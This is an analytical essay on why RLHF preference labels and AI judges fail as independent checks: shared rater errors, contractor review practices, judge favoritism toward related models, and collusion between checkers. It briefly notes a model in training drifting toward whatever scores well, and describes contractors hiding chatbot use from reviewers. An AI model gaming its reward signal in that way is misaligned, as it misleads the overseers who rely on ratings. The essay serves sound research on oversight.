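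When one person writes the prompt, the ideal answer and the rubric, all three reflect the same beliefs. Suppose a contractor who thinks antibiotics cure colds writes a prompt asking how long to take them for a cold. The ideal answer recommends a seven-day course, and the rubric awards points for stating the dose and reminding the user to finish the packet. A reviewer who checks the three documents against one another will find them consistent. If a second person had written the ideal answer from the prompt alone, and a third had written the rubric, a disagreement between them might have exposed the mistake, unless they all shared it.

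Some projects divide these jobs. Dzieza met workers who grade other people's rubrics, workers who score chatbot answers with a rubric, and workers who receive a rubric and write an ideal answer to fit it. In what Mercor calls world-building, one team invents the emails, meeting notes and forecasts of an imaginary company. Another team uses them to write requests that a model fails to handle, then adds new rubrics and ideal answers. This division of labor doesn't separate the roles in the way that matters for exploitation, because each worker builds on the previous worker's output. Someone who writes an ideal answer to satisfy a rubric will reproduce the rubric's errors.

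Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) describes Project Stagecraft, which the data company Handshake AI ran for OpenAI. It employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, from pharmacists to commercial pilots, at $50 an hour or more. Each freelancer invented a persona, such as a nurse practitioner, and wrote requests that person might give a colleague, along with the context, reference files and a description of the work to deliver. Handshake then reviewed the material twice, using an industry expert for one of the reviews, and OpenAI reviewed it a third time.

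The expert review is the most promising part of this arrangement because a reviewer who knows the field may catch a mistake that the author and a general reviewer would both make. Business Insider reports that the expert's task was to focus on details specific to the job. But all three reviews start from the author's finished work. Reviewers looking for faults in a plausible document are in much the same position as Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, who often took finding nothing against GPT-4's answer as support for it.

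### Google's raters and their consensus meetings

Google gets many of its ratings from GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. Bansal (2025) spoke to ten current and former employees for the Guardian article *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*. GlobalLogic divides its workers into generalist raters, who start at $16 an hour, and "super raters", who start at $21. Bansal describes a difference in expertise and pay rather than supervision, with small groups of super raters specializing in particular fields.

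One worker told Bansal that she typically received a prompt, written by a user or a machine, and two answers. She chose the answer that better fit the guidelines and marked any violations. Other raters then received the same cases. The design was sound up to this point, because the labeler hadn't written the prompt and a second labeler checked her work. But when two raters disagreed, they held a "consensus meeting" where, according to this worker, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers."

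When two raters meet to settle their disagreements, the company can lose track of which labels are doubtful. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. They agree on the right answer in 49% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 9%, and disagree in the other 42%. Without a meeting, the company would know which 42% of cases were doubtful, and the labels on the remaining 58% would be right 84% of the time. If they meet and the more forceful rater always wins, every label appears to have the support of two raters, but the labels are right only 70% of the time, the same as with one rater.

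Raters who meet to exchange evidence could do better than this, and Bansal notes that researchers think collaboration can improve accuracy. The simplest precaution is to save the original ratings, so a reward model can learn from the disagreement even if the raters later settle it.

The raters also had little time and often little relevant knowledge. One worker's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each. Late in 2024, Google told contractors not to skip prompts for lack of expertise, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note. A super rater told Bansal that he had to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and mathematics, of which he had "no knowledge". A second rater is little help on such questions if neither rater can answer them.

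These conditions seem to be common. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour. Of those who received an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, so it may have attracted people with grievances, but 87% is high enough that inadequate training would probably still be common even if the survey somewhat overstated it.

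Google told The Guardian that the ratings are one of many aggregated measures of how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models." If so, weaknesses in the raters' judgment would distort Google's assessment of its models more than the models themselves. But if a company uses such ratings to choose which version to release, it is still selecting for whatever pleases the raters.

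### OpenAI's evaluators and the reviewers above them

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published two reports on OpenAI's contractors, based on leaked documents and interviews. The first, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), described hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the chatbot's replies. They can't see usernames. The internal documents show them training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

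Project Lily is the clearest known case of a company using separate labelers on real users' prompts with sycophancy in mind. It is close to the opposite of the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's training, which came from the users themselves. But the contractors may read the whole conversation, so they can still defer to the user. OpenAI seems to rely on instructions to prevent that. If ChatGPT becomes less sycophantic as a result, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from using separate labelers and how much from their instructions.

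Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand people. Evaluators do the rating, and reviewers check their work. One of the reviewers' main tasks is to catch evaluators who use a chatbot to do their work. All three contractors said that reviewers may not use AI either. A document also bans Grammarly, translation tools and AI detectors, and describes the detectors as unreliable. Reviewers have to rely on signs such as repetitive wording, frequent em dashes and suspiciously fast work.

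Companies enforce the rule against using AI to complete tasks. One contractor said people lose their jobs over it "all the time", and another shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. Companies that sell human judgment have an obvious reason to be strict, and raters who consult the same chatbot may also start making the same mistakes.

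The document also tells reviewers, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI," because evaluators can hide their AI use more easily if they know what reviewers look for. This is role separation in the full sense, since it withholds information from workers to stop them from gaming the review. Dzieza shows why companies think they need it. When Mercor cut the time for a task from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, a retail expert turned off her monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to write a request they couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if it did, had it make the text sound more human.

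Keeping the criteria secret works much less well against a model in training than against a human evaluator. An evaluator who loses the job gets feedback only once, too late to use it. A model gets a score for each of tens of thousands of answers, and training moves it toward whatever scores well, even without access to the reviewers' criteria.

Some bad ratings are deliberate. A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose at random or picked the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating answers, and that doubt was probably justified. If honest raters prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time, that answer has a reward advantage of 1.39. If one rater in a hundred always picks the worse answer, the better one still wins 79.2%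 of comparisons, and its advantage falls only to 1.34. Sabotage by one rater is an extreme case of a weakness peculiar to one person, and pooling many people's ratings dilutes it even if no reviewer notices.

### Checking the worker and checking the label

Most of these layers are ordinary quality control. Reviewers check whether an evaluator followed the guidelines, understood the field and did the work personally. Without these checks, a company would soon be paying for careless work. But a model can still exploit the mistaken beliefs of a rater who follows every rule. A labeler who reads the instructions, uses the full 15 minutes and avoids chatbots will pass inspection even if they believe antibiotics cure colds, unless the reviewer knows better.

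What companies keep secret also suggests that they aim to protect the client rather than to keep labels independent. Workers on Mercor's projects often don't know which AI company they are working for or what their work is for, and their contracts forbid them to tell even colleagues if they find out. One of Google's raters said that she and her colleagues typically got as little information as possible. Yet workers on the same project ask one another for help in shared Slack channels, reviewers start from the work they are reviewing, and Google's raters have had to reconcile their verdicts face to face. To get independent labels, a company would instead tell workers enough about the purpose to judge well and keep other raters' conclusions from them.

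A company could use its existing reviewers to measure how much seeing the evaluator's verdict influences them. It would hide the verdict on a random tenth of the items and show it on the rest as usual. If reviewers disagreed with evaluators on 25% of the hidden verdicts but overturned only 10% of the visible ones, the difference would show how often they go along with a verdict they wouldn't have reached themselves. The test would not detect mistakes that both groups make.

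### What gets in the way of separation

The hardest practical problem is the delay when someone other than the prompt writer must choose an answer at every turn. An HH-RLHF conversation had about four comparisons. If a separate labeler took ten minutes over each, the writer would wait about 40 minutes, and the company would have to keep the model running and both people available throughout.

Some companies get the user's messages from a source other than the annotator, but each method has a drawback. DeepMind let a model write the user's lines, but the model may leave out the odd beliefs and bad moods that make real users hard to answer honestly. NVIDIA used finished conversations and asked annotators only about the last answer. It also replaced the chatbot's earlier answers with text from other models, because it didn't want ChatGPT's words in the dataset. The users' later messages were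 replies to the original answers, so they may not fit the replacements. For example, a request to shorten the second paragraph would now refer to a different paragraph.

A third option would be to continue each conversation from an answer picked at random and send all the pairs to separate labelers later. The writer would never have to wait for the labelers or choose an answer. But the conversation would follow the worse answer half the time, and over four turns only one conversation in sixteen would follow the better answer throughout. The data would therefore contain many exchanges in which the user tries to correct a bad reply. Such data may be useful for some purposes, but it doesn't represent conversations with the finished model well.

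Delay matters for single questions too. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical small contract as costing about $500,000 and delivering data in weekly batches over six weeks, with the early batches more likely to be discarded. Labels are most useful when they are for answers from the current model or a closely related one. Anthropic updated its models roughly once a week in the last phase of collecting HH-RLHF. If passing prompts from writers to labelers to judges had added a week, each set of labels would have been out of date at about the time it arrived, because a new model would have been ready.

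Labelers who didn't write the prompt also have to read it. A HelpSteer3 annotator had, on average, 2,638 characters of conversation to read before two answers of 1,695 characters each, so about 44% of the reading was background. Three to five people read each example, which makes at least 121,000 readings for the 40,476 examples that survived the filter. In wages alone, a 15-minute rating at Google's starting rate for generalists costs $4, so three cost $12. An hour-long comparison by an expert at Stagecraft's minimum rate costs $50.

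A company with a fixed budget has to choose between more checks and more examples. Anthropic chose more examples, and Bai and colleagues hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as good an investment as a smaller one with more validation and filtering. That choice often makes sense for reducing the effect of random errors, but it works less well against the bias in author-coupled labels, which more examples don't remove.

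Kelley (2026), in *The work of helping AI destroy work*, reported for The New York Times that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. If a third of that went to ratings done by one person, and a company wanted three people to do each rating instead, the daily bill would rise by about $2.7 million.

Separating the roles also removes context that money can't easily replace. OpenAI at first asked InstructGPT's labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful. The labelers couldn't ask customers how they would use the answer and had to speculate too much, so OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones that labelers could answer from the text, such as whether it contained violent content. These were easier to answer consistently but covered less of what OpenAI wanted to know.

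With real users, the missing context is often private. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledges that it misses some. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations, and each additional rater adds another stranger who reads them. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court that the company collecting the data is responsible for informing users. Removing more detail protects users better but gives raters less information. To rate advice about a rare illness, a contractor needs the patient's age, history and symptoms, which are also the details most likely to identify the patient.

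## How often separate raters make the same mistake

Each additional rater costs a company money and lets another stranger read a user's conversation. In return, the company hopes the second rater will catch the first one's mistakes. The second rater will catch fewer of them if the two are often wrong about the same items.

### Why agreement can mislead

Companies often judge raters by how much they agree with each other. Two raters agree when they are both right, but also when they make the same mistake. To tell these cases apart, a company needs items whose right answers it already knows.

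Suppose a company gives two labelers the same 200 comparisons, and each labeler gets 40 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second labeler would also get about a fifth of the first one's 40 mistakes wrong, so both would be wrong on about 8 comparisons. Instead, the company finds that both were wrong on 24.

| | Second labeler right | Second labeler wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler right | 144 | 16 |
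| First labeler wrong | 16 | 24 |

The two labelers are wrong on the same comparison three times as often as chance predicts, so the second catches 16 of the first one's mistakes instead of 32. But they agree on 84% of the comparisons, while labelers with unrelated mistakes would agree on only 68%. A company that chose the pair with higher agreement would therefore get the worse check. Choosing by kappa would lead to the same error, because kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for shared mistakes. If each labeler picks the first answer half the time, kappa is 0.68 for this pair and 0.36 for the pair with unrelated mistakes.

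Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that takes accuracy into account. If two raters have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

*c*_expected = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

of the items. The measure compares this with the share the company observes:

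(*c*_observed − *c*_expected) / (1 − *c*_expected).

This measure is 0 when mistakes overlap only by chance and 1 when they overlap completely. For the two labelers, it is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Because the labelers are equally accurate, 0.5 is also the correlation used in the formula for the effective number of raters.

The hard part of measuring shared mistakes is getting the right answers. If the people who write the answer key believe that antibiotics cure colds, the key will mark that mistake as correct. Random errors in the key matter less. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reversed up to 10% of its reference labels at random, the average correlation between ten automated judges' errors rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. The test also needs more items when the raters are accurate. If two labelers are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both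 be wrong on one item in 400 on average, so a 200-item test could easily miss a large excess of shared errors.

### Crowdworkers and experts

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts using the public dataset MultiPref, in which two people from each group rated each of 10,461 pairs of answers. There is no answer key, so Jha couldn't count mistakes directly. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of those pairs, mostly because one group called a tie, and they chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

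If one answer was better in each of those opposite verdicts, two people made the same mistake on about 265 pairs. The count excludes any mistakes that all four people made. But some pairs may have been matters of taste, and two people can pick the same wrong answer by chance. Chance could play a large part, since the two experts gave different labels on half of the pairs. The dataset's creators had assumed that raters within a group wouldn't vary.

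The six models in the dataset ranked the same under both groups' labels. So a company that compared two groups of raters by their rankings might think them interchangeable, even though the groups contradicted each other on one in eleven of their unanimous verdicts. Jha calculates that with ten models, the chance of at least one change in the ranking would be 86%.

These results suggest that an expert will disagree with crowdworkers in some cases where another crowdworker wouldn't, but they don't show that the expert is right.

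### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF ratings often don't reflect genuine preferences, citing data on people who rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, where people rate chatbots' answers, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 36% did. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two similarly worded requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

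Inconsistent raters may err in the same direction, so a large pool won't necessarily dilute their errors. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. If inconsistent raters tend to be lenient, a pool with many of them will be lenient too.

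But part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. There is also no answer key to show that the stricter raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

They also found that demographics, politics and psychological traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent. A company would therefore have to find these raters by showing raters the same items more than once. That wouldn't identify a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", because that rater makes the same mistake every time.

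### Raters under the same strain

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stressful working conditions push many raters toward soothing answers, but it has no data of its own. The effect should be strongest in conversations with people in distress. The strain could come from preference work itself, when conversations describe abuse or self-harm, or carry over from content moderation if the same workers do both jobs.

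An agreement check would miss such a shift. Strain could plausibly change which answers people prefer, but whether it does is unknown, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation.

A company with rater IDs and timestamps could look for gradual changes in raters' choices during long sessions, or sudden changes across many raters at once. According to the proposal, stable choices would be evidence against it, provided the analysis allows for changes in topics, models and guidelines. A cleaner test would be to give the same items to randomly chosen raters at the start and end of their shifts. Raters from another vendor could also rate those items, to help show whether the first vendor's raters share a bias.

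### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters who consult the same chatbot may share its mistakes, so it matters how many do. The newest measurements of AI use among crowdworkers come from surveys, not from preference labeling. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. These made up 8% of participants on Prolific, a site popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older crowdwork site.

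The flagged answers were more alike than the others. On a question about how drone operators should handle people's data, their average similarity in meaning was 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the other answers, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Of the flagged answers, 11% included a request to delete the data, compared with 30% of the others. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, and six of them chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants named a scientist.

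AI use may not explain all of this. About 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, so the comparison is partly between two sites. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related IP addresses, so a few people may have filled in the survey many times.

Other estimates of AI use vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a 13th. Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool. Stanford's business school describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used AI for some of their survey work. That is compatible with 8% using it in any one survey. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written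 answers from crowdworkers said they had seen AI-written ones. About a third of the 44 had noticed very similar answers from different workers.

These rates may not apply to preference labeling. A labeler who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better submits only a choice, so there is no prose to raise suspicion. Suppose that people and the chatbot are each wrong 20% of the time, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that everyone who asks the chatbot about an item gets the same answer and copies it. Two raters who never ask are both wrong on 4% of items. If each has an 8% chance of asking, they are both wrong on 4.1%. If each has an 83.7% chance, they are both wrong on 15.2%, and the second rater catches only about a quarter of the first one's mistakes.

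Showing raters a model's suggestions can also lead them to make the same mistakes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), all five annotators of an item were significantly more likely to agree when the interface pre-filled GPT-4's labels.

Annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) recorded their own judgment before seeing a model's output, so the model could help without influencing their first verdict. Among items where people and the model disagreed, the original annotators had often missed around half of the examples a label should have covered, and the model had found some of them.

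### Language models that fail together

Shared error is easier to measure in automated judges, because models can answer thousands of test questions cheaply. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also match more often than chance. But the overlap was larger for models from the same developer, and larger for more accurate models even when their developers were different.

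*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found still more overlap. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote often discarded a correct answer that a minority had given. Someone would have to look up the law to recover those answers, because nobody could identify them from the votes alone.

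Newer models have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of paired answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that each make 80 mistakes in 1,000 comparisons would share about 48, instead of about 6 if their errors were unrelated. In the same tests, errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among three of Google's Gemini models.

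Even unanimous panels can be wrong fairly often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Of the panel's 319 unanimous verdicts, 9.1% were wrong. Some items were harder for every judge, but in the main test this explained only 7–14% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and one whose judges erred independently.

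The same study estimates that people are about twice as independent as models. Ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, while labels from the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. This probably overstates how independent people are, because the answer key was the majority vote of 100 human annotators, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as the right answer.

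When models grade other models, shared mistakes also affect which models get good grades, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

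Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. One large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model had answered 71% of questions correctly and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Among 130 models, mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. A company that upgrades its model and its judge together may therefore get a more capable judge that catches a smaller share of the model's remaining mistakes.

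Automated judges may not be a neutral check on people either. The three that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers' majority verdicts 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts'. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' tastes from the preference data used to train them, but did not test this.

### When the demonstrator and the judge are related

A company may use one model as the demonstrator and a related model as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest case, in which the same model does both jobs, judging a model trained on its demonstrations. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another.

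In most pairings, each judge favored the copy that had learned from it, even though no judge was grading its own writing. The favoritism score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers. For example, a copy that wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does scores (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the average score was 24% for one of the smaller models and 28% for the other.

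With GPT-4o and Llama as the teachers, the scores were close to zero. This could mean that these two judges have no bias or that they share the same bias, since the score measures only differences between judges.

Li and colleagues also examined judges that were different models from the demonstrator but related to it, either because one had learned from the other or because both belonged to the same family. Favoritism increased with the closeness of the relation and with the share of model-written text in the training data, and it was strongest on subjective questions. So a company that uses one version of GPT as demonstrator and another as judge doesn't get an independent opinion, even though it has separated the roles.

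The study involved only models, but something similar could happen with people. If one vendor teaches its demonstrators and labelers the same style guide, the labelers may reward a model for sounding like the demonstrators.

### What makes errors differ

Superficial changes do little to make models' errors differ. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, changing how judges were prompted for a verdict had no measurable effect on the correlation between them in the main test. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, higher than the average between different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prompting the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

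Giving raters different questions may help more than rewording the same one. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) gave ten AI judges separate criteria, such as truthfulness, clarity and conciseness. The average of the ten scores explained 50% of the variation in a set of simulated people's ratings, compared with 35% for the best single judge. The simulated people cared about several qualities, so part of the gain must come from covering more of those qualities rather than from catching more mistakes.

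Raters' information and tools can matter more than the number of raters. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a second student with the same ten minutes would probably have written much the same simple tests and missed the same bugs, which the official tests found. A pharmacist would object to the seven-day course of antibiotics, and so might a labeler with a medical reference open. For human raters, this is mostly an inference from such cases. *Whose Gold?* shows that experts and crowdworkers reach different verdicts, but no study covered here compares how many mistakes a second rater catches with and without an extra source of information.

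A second rater whose errors differ more from the first's can be the worse choice if it creates too many disagreements to settle. Suppose an automated judge makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 comparisons. The averages in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* imply that a second judge of the same quality would catch about 32 of them, and that the two would disagree on about 65 comparisons. The study's smaller open-weight judges were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. One of these would catch about 44 of the 80 mistakes, but it would disagree with the first judge on about 348 comparisons, and the first judge would be right in roughly 304 of those. If a company can pay experts to settle 65 disputes but not 348, it should choose the stronger second judge, even though that judge catches fewer mistakes.

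## Collusion between parties meant to check each other

Two raters can also agree on a wrong verdict because both gain from it. This is collusion, which means coordination between parties who are meant to check each other. It requires a common interest in a wrong verdict and a way to agree on it. Raters who share an error, by contrast, are each trying to get the answer right and would welcome a correction.

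Parties can sometimes collude without communicating. Suppose a company pays labelers a bonus for agreeing with each other, and comparing two answers properly takes ten minutes. Labelers who work honestly and independently agree 70% of the time. If they all pick the longer answer, the work takes seconds and they always agree. Labelers who have never met could all settle on this rule, because length is the first thing a labeler in a hurry would notice. The company sees perfect agreement, and its reward model learns to prefer long answers.

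### Side deals between a supervisor and a worker

The standard economic model of this problem comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper on what happens when a worker and the person checking the work can make a private deal. In its main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The employer sees only that the parts arrive, so she hires a supervisor to inspect a sample and report the number of faults.

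If the supervisor and the worker can't make side deals, a flat wage makes the supervisor honest, because he gains nothing by lying. The employer can then cut the worker's pay for each fault the supervisor reports, which gives the worker a reason to be careful. By paying the supervisor's wage, the employer learns as much as she would by inspecting the parts herself.

If each reported fault costs the worker $10, he can secretly offer the supervisor $5 for every fault left out of the report, and both come out $5 ahead. Paying the supervisor a bonus for each reported fault doesn't solve the problem if the two have agreed in advance to share what they earn, because they then care only about their joint pay. If their joint pay falls with each reported fault, they hide the faults. If the bonus cancels the penalty, faults cost the pair nothing, so the worker has no reason to avoid them. No bonus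 makes the reports useful, and the employer would do better not to hire a supervisor.

Tirole presents this as an extreme case. If the employer can observe anything else that depends on quality, such as how many parts customers return, she can tie the supervisor's pay to that, and he becomes useful again. Colluding parties usually exchange favors rather than money, and favors are easier to exchange in a long relationship. Tirole suggests this is one reason organizations hire outside consultants and move civil servants around.

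*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to a worker who pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor. The supervisor then has no findings to lie about, because he never looked. A reviewer who approves a friend's labels without reading them colludes in the same way, but without payment.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much incentives matter even when the checker is a separate party. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

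Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. At these plants:

- The researchers assigned the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited plants of this kind themselves, repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
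- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

The other plants kept the usual system and paid about 24,000 rupees per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the usual system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The table shows how many airborne particle readings fell just below the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

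| | Auditors' reports | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some misreporting remained, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from honest reports.

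The most useful result for role separation comes from audit firms that worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system. They had the same training and equipment under both systems, so better auditors can't explain the difference. The auditors were separate from the plants under both systems, but only the new one gave them a good reason to act independently.

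The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because all the plants in the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe if there were no independent measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors weren't randomly assigned to plants. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but this evidence comes from a comparison over time, not a randomized one.

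As a rough calculation, suppose a reviewer saves ten minutes, worth $2.67 at $16 an hour, by approving a label without reading the answers, and the company rechecks one item in five. If a recheck always exposed a careless approval, a penalty of about $13 would make carelessness unprofitable. But a recheck exposes it only when the label was wrong. If a quarter of labels are wrong, the reviewer gets caught on one item in twenty, and the penalty has to be about $53. Careless reviewers are harder to catch when the labelers are more accurate.

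Someone also has to monitor whoever does the rechecking. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineering colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if the program had lasted longer than two years.

### Pairs who profit together

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, found that working in pairs made people less honest when both partners gained from lying, although having a partner who can see what they do could make people more honest. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then did the same with another die. If the two reported numbers matched, each player received that many euros, and otherwise neither received anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

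Honest players would match 16.7% of the time, but the pairs reported matches 81.5% of the time, and half of the second players reported a match in every round. People who played both parts alone reported matches 55% of the time. The study had only 20 pairs and 36 individuals, but a repeat in Britain found about as much lying among pairs.

The players coordinated through their reports alone. In all 5 pairs where the first player claimed a six in every round, the second player always matched it. In the other 15 pairs, only 5 second players reported a match every time. In one pair, both players had been reporting fours when the second player answered a four with a six, at a cost of €4, apparently to propose a more profitable number.

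The second player is like a judge who sees the labeler's verdict before giving their own. A company that pays the labeler and the judge when they agree has more or less recreated the game. When the second player instead received a flat €1 per round regardless of the reports, matches fell to about 42%. That is still more than twice the honest rate, even though these second players gained nothing by lying. Some people will evidently lie to help a partner, so a reviewer with no financial stake may still be lenient with a colleague.

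Hiding the first number from the second player would help more, because the second player would have nothing to copy. But both players could still report six every time. In comparisons between answers, the equivalent is a rule such as always picking the longer one.

Supervisors can collude in their subordinates' dishonesty just by choosing to ignore it. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe this willful ignorance as a prime case of corrupt collaboration, and give Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example.

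### Collusion among crowdworkers

Crowdsourcing researchers worried about collusion long before RLHF. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) notes that majority voting, then the most common way to get reliable answers from unreliable workers, is vulnerable to workers who coordinate. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, defines colluding workers as those who "share information to gain an advantage" and describes attempts to identify them from their past work. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a study that sorted collusion among spam workers into three patterns and trained a program to recognize the workers involved.

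Labelers can share information without colluding. Asking colleagues in a Slack channel how to interpret a guideline may make a labeler more accurate, though a bad answer could give everyone in the channel the same misconception. But if a labeler asks which answer the others chose, the second rating is almost useless as a check on the first, even if nobody meant to cheat. No one knows how often labelers of preference data do either.

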